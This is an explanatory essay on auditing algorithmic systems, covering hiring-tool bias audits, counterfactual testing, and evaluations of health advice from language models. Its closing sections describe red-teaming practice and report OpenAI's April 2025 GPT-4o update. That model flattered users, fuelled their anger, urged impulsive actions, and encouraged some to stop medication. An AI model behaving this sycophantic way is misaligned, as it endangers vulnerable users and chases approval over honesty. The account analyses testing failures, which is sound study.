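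Selective posting can make the published figures almost useless for judging the tools in use. Suppose auditors examine 200 tools and find at least one low ratio in half of them. If employers post 20% of the clean audits and 2% of those with a low ratio, the public sees 20 clean audits and two with a low ratio, so about 91% look clean. The public would see the same proportion if 91% of all the tools were clean and employers posted audits at random.

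Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier 386 came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

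All the low ratios in the larger collection came from breakdowns by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit of sex alone would have found no low ratios in any of the 116.

Even a breakdown by the right group depends on knowing who belongs to it. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits on each group's selection rate. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and another $x$ applicants have no group recorded, its true rate lies between

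$$\frac{k}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+x}{a+x} .$$

In the example of 100 women, of whom 40 advanced, suppose there were another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60%. The men's rate was 50%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the published audits with enough information for the calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, that share fell to 28%.

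The city's rules allow other gaps. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and American Indians. Employers without enough data of their own may use test data, and in one audit the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

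In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city department responsible has since become more active overall under its commissioner, Sam Levine. If the department turns to hiring tools, employers may find it harder to withhold bad audit results, but auditors will still compare the same few groups.

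### Splitting the averages further

Pooling also hid disparities in the largest independent study of a hiring vendor's decisions. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

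Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions pooled, every racial group's impact ratio was well above 0.8, as pymetrics' own researchers had found earlier. Bommasani and colleagues got different results when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact |
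|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms, so the researchers adjusted the last column using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction lowers the figure for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.62%, or 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race.

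Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers had to exclude many positions for lack of data.

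In an extreme case described by Bommasani and colleagues, a vendor recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, yet its selection rates could still be equal when the jobs are pooled. At pymetrics, the many positions without adverse impact diluted the ones that had it. Grouping positions by occupation undid this dilution only in architecture and engineering, where the ratio for Black applicants was 0.65. The researchers want auditors to test each position separately, but an example in New York's guidance appears to merge data from several employers.

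Testing by position still does not establish whether the games assessed anyone correctly, since the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done in the job. For instance, a breakdown by race and position would not reveal that an applicant had played badly because their phone screen was cracked. pymetrics also reused an applicant's gameplay for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several employers.

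The researchers found a possible trace of such problems by following individuals across their applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bad sessions could explain some of the excess, but so could real differences in aptitude, and the data cannot separate the two.

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, followed a similar course. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, draw up shortlists and send them to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

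Splitting the entries by salary revealed a gap in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, where 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men made the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.786. In jobs paying less, the ratio was 1.01. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones. The mid-salary gap is statistically significant, but the test only rules out equal rates for men and women, not a true ratio of 0.8 or higher. Galdón-Clavell advises caution with results this close to that threshold.

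Both audits mainly uncovered variables that were missing from earlier or simpler breakdowns. pymetrics knew which position each person had applied for, and Barcelona Activa's records included salary bands. An auditor with those records can fix the problem by rerunning the comparison with one more column. If nobody recorded a variable, such as the reason for a gap in someone's work history, the auditor must first collect it.

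The Barcelona audit also had gaps that no other column in its dataset could fill. The auditor had no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so it could not test whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by experience, so the platform held at least some information that the auditor did not. No one recorded the search terms and filters that staff used, although the available filters included sex and age.

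No one aged 55 or over appeared in the pipeline, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. An impact ratio could not have exposed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing candidates' ages with the official labour force survey. The absence may be an artefact, for example if someone removed older people's records while preparing the data. If it is real, older people either never got onto the platform or disappeared before the first recorded step.

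### A child-risk audit that found omissions

Eticas, which also carried out the Barcelona audit, found a similar problem several years earlier in a government system for identifying children at risk. The system covers 3.9 million children in a Latin American country that Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name. It uses 280 variables from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records. Each month, it lists children for local offices in pilot areas to prioritise and suggests an alert for those in the top 5% of estimated risk.

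The auditors found that the developers had excluded all 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents on file, from the training and test data. The system scored these children anyway. An ordinary comparison by age could easily have missed this. Eticas calculated a disparity ratio of 1.8 for predicted risk at ages 14 to 17 from the test data, which contained no one over 15, so the figure can describe only the 14- and 15-year-olds. To find the omission, the auditors had to compare the children in the training data with the children the system was scoring. They had the unusually broad access to data that this required because an international institution that had funded the system wanted the audit.

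The developers had also deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still got higher predicted risk, with a disparity figure of 1.0 against 0.78 for other children. Other inputs presumably carried some of the same information. For example, predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Because indigenous status was excluded, no one could monitor the disparity through the model's own variables.

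An auditor who looked only at the numbers could have misread the result for migrant children. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Eticas thought the model was more likely to be overlooking migrants than being too harsh on citizens, since many migrants have no national identity number and so leave fewer traces in official records.

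The auditors advised the government to record indigenous and migrant status so that future auditors could break down the model's results by both, but not to use either variable in the model itself. This is a practical remedy when an auditor can name the missing variable and officials can collect it safely. It would not help with children whom the authorities had never noticed. The model predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates them from their family, and many children suffer serious harm without entering one. Like the US algorithm that predicted health costs instead of health need, the model could predict its target accurately and still miss people who needed help.

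Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings only in 2026, and they do not know whether anyone acted on the advice. Outsiders cannot check the findings because the two describe their own firm's work on an unnamed system.

### Auditing with restricted data

Few external auditors get as much data as Eticas did. An organisation may give them a small sample, remove columns to protect privacy, or supply artificial records that resemble the real ones. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to test how such restrictions affect comparisons between groups. They trained one model to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among about 222,000 people in New York State. They measured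 racial gaps in the models' predictions, first with the full audit data and then with restricted versions.

Small samples sometimes gave the wrong answer about which group the model disadvantaged. In the parole data, the true difference between Black and White people in the rate of predicted reoffending was 7 percentage points. This difference was reversed in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and in a quarter of samples of 500.

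Removing columns was more dangerous. When the simulated auditor had to query the model without some of its important inputs, large gaps between groups shrank towards zero. An auditor can see that a sample is small or that some values are blank, but outsiders often have no list of the model's inputs, so they may not realise that a column is missing. Blank values that affected only the disadvantaged group also distorted the results, making fair results look unfair and slightly reducing the large gaps.

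Artificial records were the least reliable substitute. To create an extreme case, Zaccour and colleagues reassigned the race labels so that 95% of people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. When they used a program called PrivBayes to generate artificial records from this data, the two groups still appeared to fare equally in those records. The three other generators they tried preserved only part of the disparity.

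Simple tables of totals were much more reliable. They gave the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with random noise added so that no one could work out an individual's record. The gaps between groups stayed accurate enough for a sound verdict unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. However, someone has to choose the groups before producing the table. An auditor who had received only a table of Barcelona's shortlists by sex could not have split it by salary.

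## Changing one input at a time

An auditor can check for discrimination by copying a case, changing one entry and comparing the two outputs. This counterfactual test doesn't require results for whole groups, outcome data or knowledge of how the system works, but it can examine only facts that the system takes as inputs.

### From housing testers to software

Researchers used this method on landlords and employers long before they used it on software. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes large housing studies from the 1970s. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored them, and community groups helped run them. Testers went looking for homes, and differences in how they were treated revealed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country. But even carefully matched testers differ in ways researchers cannot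 observe. If one tester is more at ease with strangers, a landlord may be reacting to that rather than to race.

Fictitious job applications gave researchers more control. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés and using the applicants' names to signal race. Those with names that suggested they were Black got far fewer callbacks. Names are an imperfect signal of race, since they can also suggest other traits, such as social class.

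With software, the match can be exact. Some auditors write "sock puppets", programs that pose as users of a website. An auditor who can query a system directly can submit a file twice, changing one field the second time, so that no other recorded input differs.

The extra control limits what an audit can find. A human tester has a voice, a body and a history, and may run into a problem that nobody planned to test, whereas a fictitious file contains only what the researcher put in it. Because the file describes no real person, nobody can find out later whether the decision was right for the applicant.

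These studies also usually cover only one step of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

### What a changed output shows

If a system always gives the same output for the same file, and its output changes when only the applicant's sex changes, it responds to sex. One such pair refutes a claim that it never does. Testing language models takes more care because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model recommends an interview 60% of the time for the same résumé. Two runs on that résumé will differ 48% of the time, so the auditor has to run each version many times.

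An unchanged output shows much less than a changed one. Suppose a tool takes five points off women's scores and advances anyone who scores at least 50. An auditor who sees only the decisions will see no change when switching the sex on a file that would score 30 or 80 for a man. The decision flips only if the man's score is at least 50 but below 55. If 4% of files fall in that range, an auditor who tests 30 random files has a 29% chance of missing the penalty.

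More files would solve that problem, but they would not help with an unrepresented variable. Let $x_j$ be the input the auditor changes, and $x_{-j}$ the rest of the file. The test measures

$$\delta_j(x) = s(x_j', x_{-j}) - s(x_j, x_{-j}).$$

$U$ is not part of $x$, so the auditor cannot change it. Two people who differ only in $U$ have the same file, and the difference between their outputs is $s(x) - s(x) = 0$. Let $r(x,u)$ be the right output for a person with file $x$ and hidden fact $u$. The error $s(x) - r(x,u)$ can be any size while the measured difference remains zero.

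The screening tool that rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap still rejects an applicant when the auditor changes only their sex, but may accept them when the auditor fills the gap with a job. The auditor learns that the gap caused the rejection, but not why the applicant has one.

A benefits program can be even harder to test this way. Suppose a program calculates payments from bank deposits, and a claimant's sister has just repaid a $600 loan by depositing the money in the claimant's account. Changing the claimant's name, age or sex doesn't change the payment. Deleting the deposit raises it, which would be correct if the $600 were wages. The program passes all these tests even though it underpays the claimant by counting the loan repayment as income.

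### Applicants who could not exist

The opposite problem arises when the system does record an attribute. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) discusses how likely a 27-year-old applicant would have been to get a loan had the applicant been a woman. Gender influences other entries on the form, directly and indirectly, so changing only the gender entry does not show what the form would contain if the same person were a woman. In an extreme case, changing only the sex in a man's medical file could produce a record of a woman recovering from prostate surgery.

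Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing the attribute together with everything it influences. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other recorded features, $B$ the unrecorded background factors and $\hat Y$ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(B) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(B) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big).$$

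The left side describes the prediction for the actual person, and the right side describes what it would be for the same person, with the same background factors, had their protected attribute been $a'$.

Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is $X = B + 2A$, where $B$ is aggression and $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Each point of aggression costs the insurer $100 in claims.

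For a member of the group with an aggression score of 3, the insurer sees only $X = 5$ and $A = 1$. Kusner and colleagues' calculation first infers the background factor, which gives $B = 5 - 2 = 3$. It then sets $A$ to 0 and recalculates whatever depends on it, so $X$ becomes 3. Finally, it runs the pricing rule on the new values.

| Pricing rule | Actual premium | Only group changed | Group and its effects changed |
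|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × X$ | $500 | $500 | $300 |
| $100 × (X − 2A)$ | $300 | $500 | $300 |

The simple test wrongly clears the first rule, which overcharges this driver by $200, and wrongly flags the second, which charges equally aggressive drivers the same. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model like this one, an ordinary regression on both race and car colour gives the second rule, so leaving race out may introduce the unfairness.

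Finding the correct answer requires knowing that $X = B + 2A$. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally verify such equations, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They suggest treating the model as provisional and revising it if later measurements of a hidden variable contradict it.

A causal model can also lack the variable that matters. Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 US law students. In one version, they assumed race, sex and a hidden quantity called "knowledge" influence a student's earlier grades, entrance-exam score and first-year law school grade. Under that model, a standard predictor using all the data was unfair by race but looked fair by sex, because the fitted model gave sex little influence on earlier grades and exam scores. The check relied on this model being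 true. The model had no variable for jobs, so a student whose grades had suffered because of a night job would appear to have less knowledge.

### Whether sex is a separate cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a more fundamental objection to the causal approach. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants because women applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, the gap vanished. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. To isolate direct discrimination, an analyst changes sex and holds the department fixed.

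That calculation assumes "modularity", meaning that an analyst can change one link in the diagram without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this fails for sex and race. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, not an effect of a separate trait called sex. Similarly, if an analyst tried to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding constant a person's belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the Pope's authority, it is unclear what "Catholic" would still mean. They want researchers to set out what makes up a social category before arguing about which treatment of it is unfair.

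Kusner and colleagues had defended a more modest reading, in which "race" is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, some of which researchers can make. For example, changing the name on a job application changes the race an employer perceives.

That modest reading still holds for software audits, because if an auditor edits one entry and the score drops, the system responded to that entry, whatever sex or race ultimately is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a stronger objection to concluding that a system is free of sex discrimination when editing the "sex" field leaves the score unchanged. The system might still mark down graduates of women's colleges. Kusner and colleagues would also reject that conclusion, since they want the auditor to change the consequences of sex as well. The two groups disagree about whether a causal model can identify the right consequences, and in practice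 an auditor can edit only those on file.

### Auditing hiring decisions one by one

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August, avoids causal models and asks only how a particular scoring system uses its inputs. The auditor sorts the inputs into "merit" features and protected attributes with their close proxies. For each applicant, the auditor resets the protected inputs to those of an advantaged group and scores the file again. The shift is

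$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0}),$$

where $x_{P \to 0}$ is the file with the protected inputs reset. The audit flags a decision if the reset moves the score across the cut-off. This takes two queries per applicant.

Barach tested the method on models trained for the study, not on an employer's software. The main dataset, Adult, contains US census records. Earning more than $50,000 stood in for advancing in a hiring process. Education, weekly hours and class of work counted as merit, and the protected inputs were sex, race and being over 40. In a test set of 14,653 people, the reset changed 8.0% of decisions. The model had rejected 0.90% of the people, about 130, whom it would have advanced after the reset. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of those people, while choosing decisions by group membership found 6%.

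That saves a human reviewer work, but it is weaker evidence that the method detects unfairness. Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes after the reset, then measures how well the size of the change predicts such decisions. In the remaining 7.1% of decisions, the model advanced people it would have rejected after the reset. They made up more than half of the people it advanced, who were only 12.8% of the total. One possible reason is that the audit treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, as age discrimination law does, although older people in census data tend to earn more.

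In one case, a rejected applicant's score from the model rose from 28.1 to 66.3 points after the reset. The audit's explanation attributes losses of 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These total about 21.5 points, leaving more than 16 points of the increase unexplained. The gap may arise because the explanation comes from a linear approximation of the model.

Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features that correlate with the protected ones, and warns that the audit misses any proxy it has not been given. For example, someone may work 20 hours a week because they are looking after a parent, but the audit does not change those hours because it counts them as merit. An auditor could reclassify hours as a proxy, but that would also ignore the difference between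 carers and people who prefer to work less. The two groups differ only in their reasons, which census records of this kind do not include.

### Plots and explanations of scores

Auditors also use charts and numerical breakdowns to explain a system's outputs. To draw an individual conditional expectation plot, they take one file, vary one input across its range and plot the output. A partial-dependence plot averages these curves over $n$ files:

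$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(v, x_{i,-j}).$$

Each curve is a series of counterfactual tests, so it has the same limit. Hansen and Loftus (2023) point out in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that such plots can show relationships only with variables that are explicit inputs. The average can also hide a relationship with an input. If an extra year of age raises the chance of an interview by two percentage points for half the applicants and lowers it by two for the other half, the partial-dependence plot is flat.

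Hansen and Loftus simulated a job market of 2,000 people in which age affected men and women differently. Only 23% of one gender applied, compared with 63% of the other, so a model trained on the applicants learned from an unrepresentative group. An auditor who changed the inputs on an applicant's file could not find out why so many others had not applied.

Hansen and Loftus left feature-attribution methods such as SHAP for future work, but the limit follows from the arithmetic. SHAP divides a score among the inputs:

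$$s(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j ,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average output and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of input $j$. The contributions account for the entire score, so none of it is left for a missing variable. Applied to a score like Kathryn's, SHAP might assign many points to the number of prescribers but, like the formula itself, could not identify one of them as a vet.

### Adding the missing fact to a prompt

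Language models seem to avoid this problem, because an auditor can write the missing fact into the prompt. For example, the auditor can ask twice for advice on fasting, mentioning a stomach ulcer in only one of the prompts, and compare the answers. If the advice stays the same, the auditor has found a failure that no test of a fixed input form could reveal.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale, analysing more than 1.7 million answers to medical cases in which only the patient's social or demographic description varied. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), changing the description alone changed the models' recommendations on triage, tests and referrals. When Kempermann and colleagues added five facts about the user to each question, the safety rating for highly vulnerable users rose only from 3 to almost 4 out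 of 7.

These tests measure what a model does when it knows the fact. The risk to real users also depends on how many of them mention it. Let $q$ be the share of affected users who do, $h_1$ the rate of unsafe answers when they do, and $h_0$ the rate when they don't. The overall rate is

$$q\,h_1 + (1-q)\,h_0 .$$

Suppose 2% of answers to users with ulcers are unsafe when the prompt mentions the ulcer and 40% when it does not. If 90% of these users mention their ulcers, 5.8% of all answers to this group are unsafe. If only 30% do, 28.6% are. An auditor who always mentions the ulcer in the prompt would find 2% in both cases.

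Good estimates of $q$ are scarce. Kempermann and colleagues compared the five health facts that users said they would be most likely to disclose with the five that professionals considered most relevant, and found that an average of 4.5 matched. For financial topics, the average was 3.75. These overlaps are encouraging, but people may disclose less in practice than when a researcher hands them a list.

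Real conversations suggest that people often leave important details out of their first health question. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied 11,000 health conversations and found people who asked for a diagnosis or treatment and gave important details only later. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value, then added that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. Patients do not always know which details matter. The paper gives examples, not a rate of omission, but 55% of the conversations had only one turn, so those users sent no later message that could have supplied a missing fact.

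*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which language models performed much worse when context arrived over several turns than when they had it from the start. An auditor who puts every relevant fact in the first message therefore tests the model under unusually good conditions.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tried the reverse, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to test whether four recent models would detect that something was missing. In a sample of 50 answers, AI judges considered 76% appropriately cautious on average, while a panel of three doctors, including Afrasyab, approved 54%. The cuts were crude, and of the 33 different prompts in that sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. A user who doesn't think to mention an ulcer writes a complete sentence, which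 gives the model less evidence that something is missing.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella came closer to ordinary use by collecting full chat histories from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories included 5,657 health conversations that followed earlier chats containing relevant personal facts. An AI judge rated the risk of each conversation with and without those facts. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the facts were rated high-risk with them. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country.

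Here too, the judge may mark down almost any advice after reading about an illness. Rating the same replies against a stranger's history would show how large that effect is. The study also mixes two kinds of failure. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually disclosed the important fact. Either it was in the same conversation and the model failed to act on it, or it was in an earlier conversation that the model may not have had access to. The study misses illnesses that users never mentioned to ChatGPT, because the judge's information would not include them either.

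## Red-teaming and other tests before release

Writing a fact into a prompt works only if the auditor already suspects that the fact matters. Red-teamers need less prior knowledge, because they are looking for any input that makes the system behave badly. They often work before release, while the developer can still fix what they find. The practice began in war games, in which one team tries to think like the enemy, and was later adopted in computer security.

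### Proposing, trying and judging

In red-teaming, people or programs propose inputs and try them on some version of the system, and a person or another model judges whether the output is harmful.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company red-teams its models with outside experts. OpenAI staff usually first decide which areas to test, then choose testers to match. For the o1 models, for instance, scientists examined advice on biology experiments and laboratory safety. The testers get instructions and access to a version of the model, sometimes an early one without safeguards. They typically record each prompt with the model's reply and grade the risk. This method can find problems that nobody had listed. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's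 voice without being asked.

If testers miss an input that causes a harmful reply, more searching may find it. Flawed judging is harder to fix, because a judge who sees only the transcript can pass a harmful reply even when a tester has typed the right question. The harm may depend on things the transcript doesn't show, such as the user's illness, how much they rely on the chatbot, or what they do afterwards.

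In an example from Kempermann and colleagues, a user asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating a bit less, walking more, weighing themselves once or twice a week and measuring their waist every fortnight. The judging model rated the reply 5 out of 7 for a generic user, but only 2 or 3 when told that the user was a 17-year-old who had only recently regained weight after anorexia, for whom weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse. The reply did advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end. A red-teamer could easily have tried this question and recorded a pass.

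*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a reply "user-specific unsafe" when it is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group.

Expert judges have the same difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. One said raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Another said reassurance might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

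Jafari and colleagues, however, attribute the disagreement mostly to different clinical philosophies rather than missing information. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries, because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Giving all three raters the same patient history would not have resolved this difference, but they would have been rating advice to the same patient.

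### Rating the same reply twice

To measure how much a judge misses, researchers can have the same reply rated with and without information about the user. Kempermann and colleagues did this with 48 questions and 72 invented profiles, and found the two-point drop for highly vulnerable users described earlier. When the judging model had the user information, its instructions allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. Up to half of the drop could therefore come from the instructions rather than from anything the judge found in the advice.

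Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied real ChatGPT histories, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the replies. They gave it a profile drawn from each user's earlier chats and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less out of 7.

| Country | Users | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 176 | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
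| Brazil | 107 | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 83 | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 61 | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Random errors by the judge would raise scores about as often as lower them. Depending on the country, 34% to 41% of conversations scored lower with the profile and only 12% to 14% scored higher, so random error cannot explain the whole shift. Even among the 1,757 conversations that got a perfect 7 without the profile, about 200 were rated high-risk with it. The profiles also corrected some false alarms, since 6% to 10% of the conversations first rated high-risk no longer were.

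These percentages do not apply to ChatGPT users in general. The participants were paid crowdworkers, and the conversations with enough history for a profile were riskier than average even before the judge saw the profile. The researchers also did not know what happened to anyone's health.

Both studies relied on AI judges, which can be too lenient as well as too harsh. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) compared 15 clinicians with an early version of the AI judge used in VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots that discuss mental health. Of the judge's ratings, 88% were "best practice", compared with 46% of the clinicians'. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging" 7% of the time, and the judge never did.

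### Who does the testing, and for how long

The inputs testers propose depend on what they know. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw the work as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and they tended to measure success by how much of that space they covered and how many attempts produced a bad reply. This approach makes sense when the danger lies in the prompt, but less so for the weight-loss question, which is harmless when most people ask it. Only three of the 22 worked in industry, so company teams may be more varied.

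A more varied team covers more circumstances. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that members of the public can find real-world failures that expert testers do not anticipate, for example across languages and cultures. But any team is small compared with the number of users. If one user in 500 has a condition that makes a common piece of advice dangerous, a team of 100 randomly chosen people has only an 18% chance of including anyone with it. Recruiting doctors would help, because a doctor could think of the condition from memory.

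Short tests are a separate problem. Of the 22 people interviewed, 19 worked with single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one prompt and reads one reply. Someone may gradually stop calling friends over several months because a chatbot is easier to talk to, and every reply may look kind. A tester who uses the model for an afternoon doesn't have time to become dependent on it in this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

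OpenAI has described in unusual detail how one set of tests before release failed. On 24 April 2025, it began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

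OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals determine which kinds of reply a model learns to produce more often during training. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

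Before release, OpenAI ran the model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users but also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The company then ran an A/B test comparing thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it.

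OpenAI staff also spent time chatting with the model, a step they call "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update.

None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test could not make up for this because people often like being agreed with. Its averages could also hide poor outcomes for a small group, as the pooled hiring figures did. Even people harmed by sycophancy may be satisfied. Someone who wants to stop taking their medication may well give a thumbs-up to a reply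 that encourages them to stop.

Users noticed the change quickly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Some came from ordinary use, and others from people provoking the model to see what it would say. OpenAI was monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it realized something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

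Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy was unusually easy to expose on social media because it seemed to affect everybody and the examples were often funny or outrageous. Bad advice that harms only people with one uncommon illness would attract far less attention, which is one reason they want an organised system for user reports.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users opt in to trying a model before launch, and to publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI had said in its first account that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

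The developer ran these tests, and nearly everything known about them comes from the developer. The episode is only partly a case of an unrepresented variable. The tests had no category for excessive agreement, which a tester looking for it could have found in a transcript without knowing anything about the user. But the severity of the harm does depend on the user's circumstances, since praise for stopping a medicine is far more dangerous for someone with psychosis than for someone inventing a story to see how the model responds.

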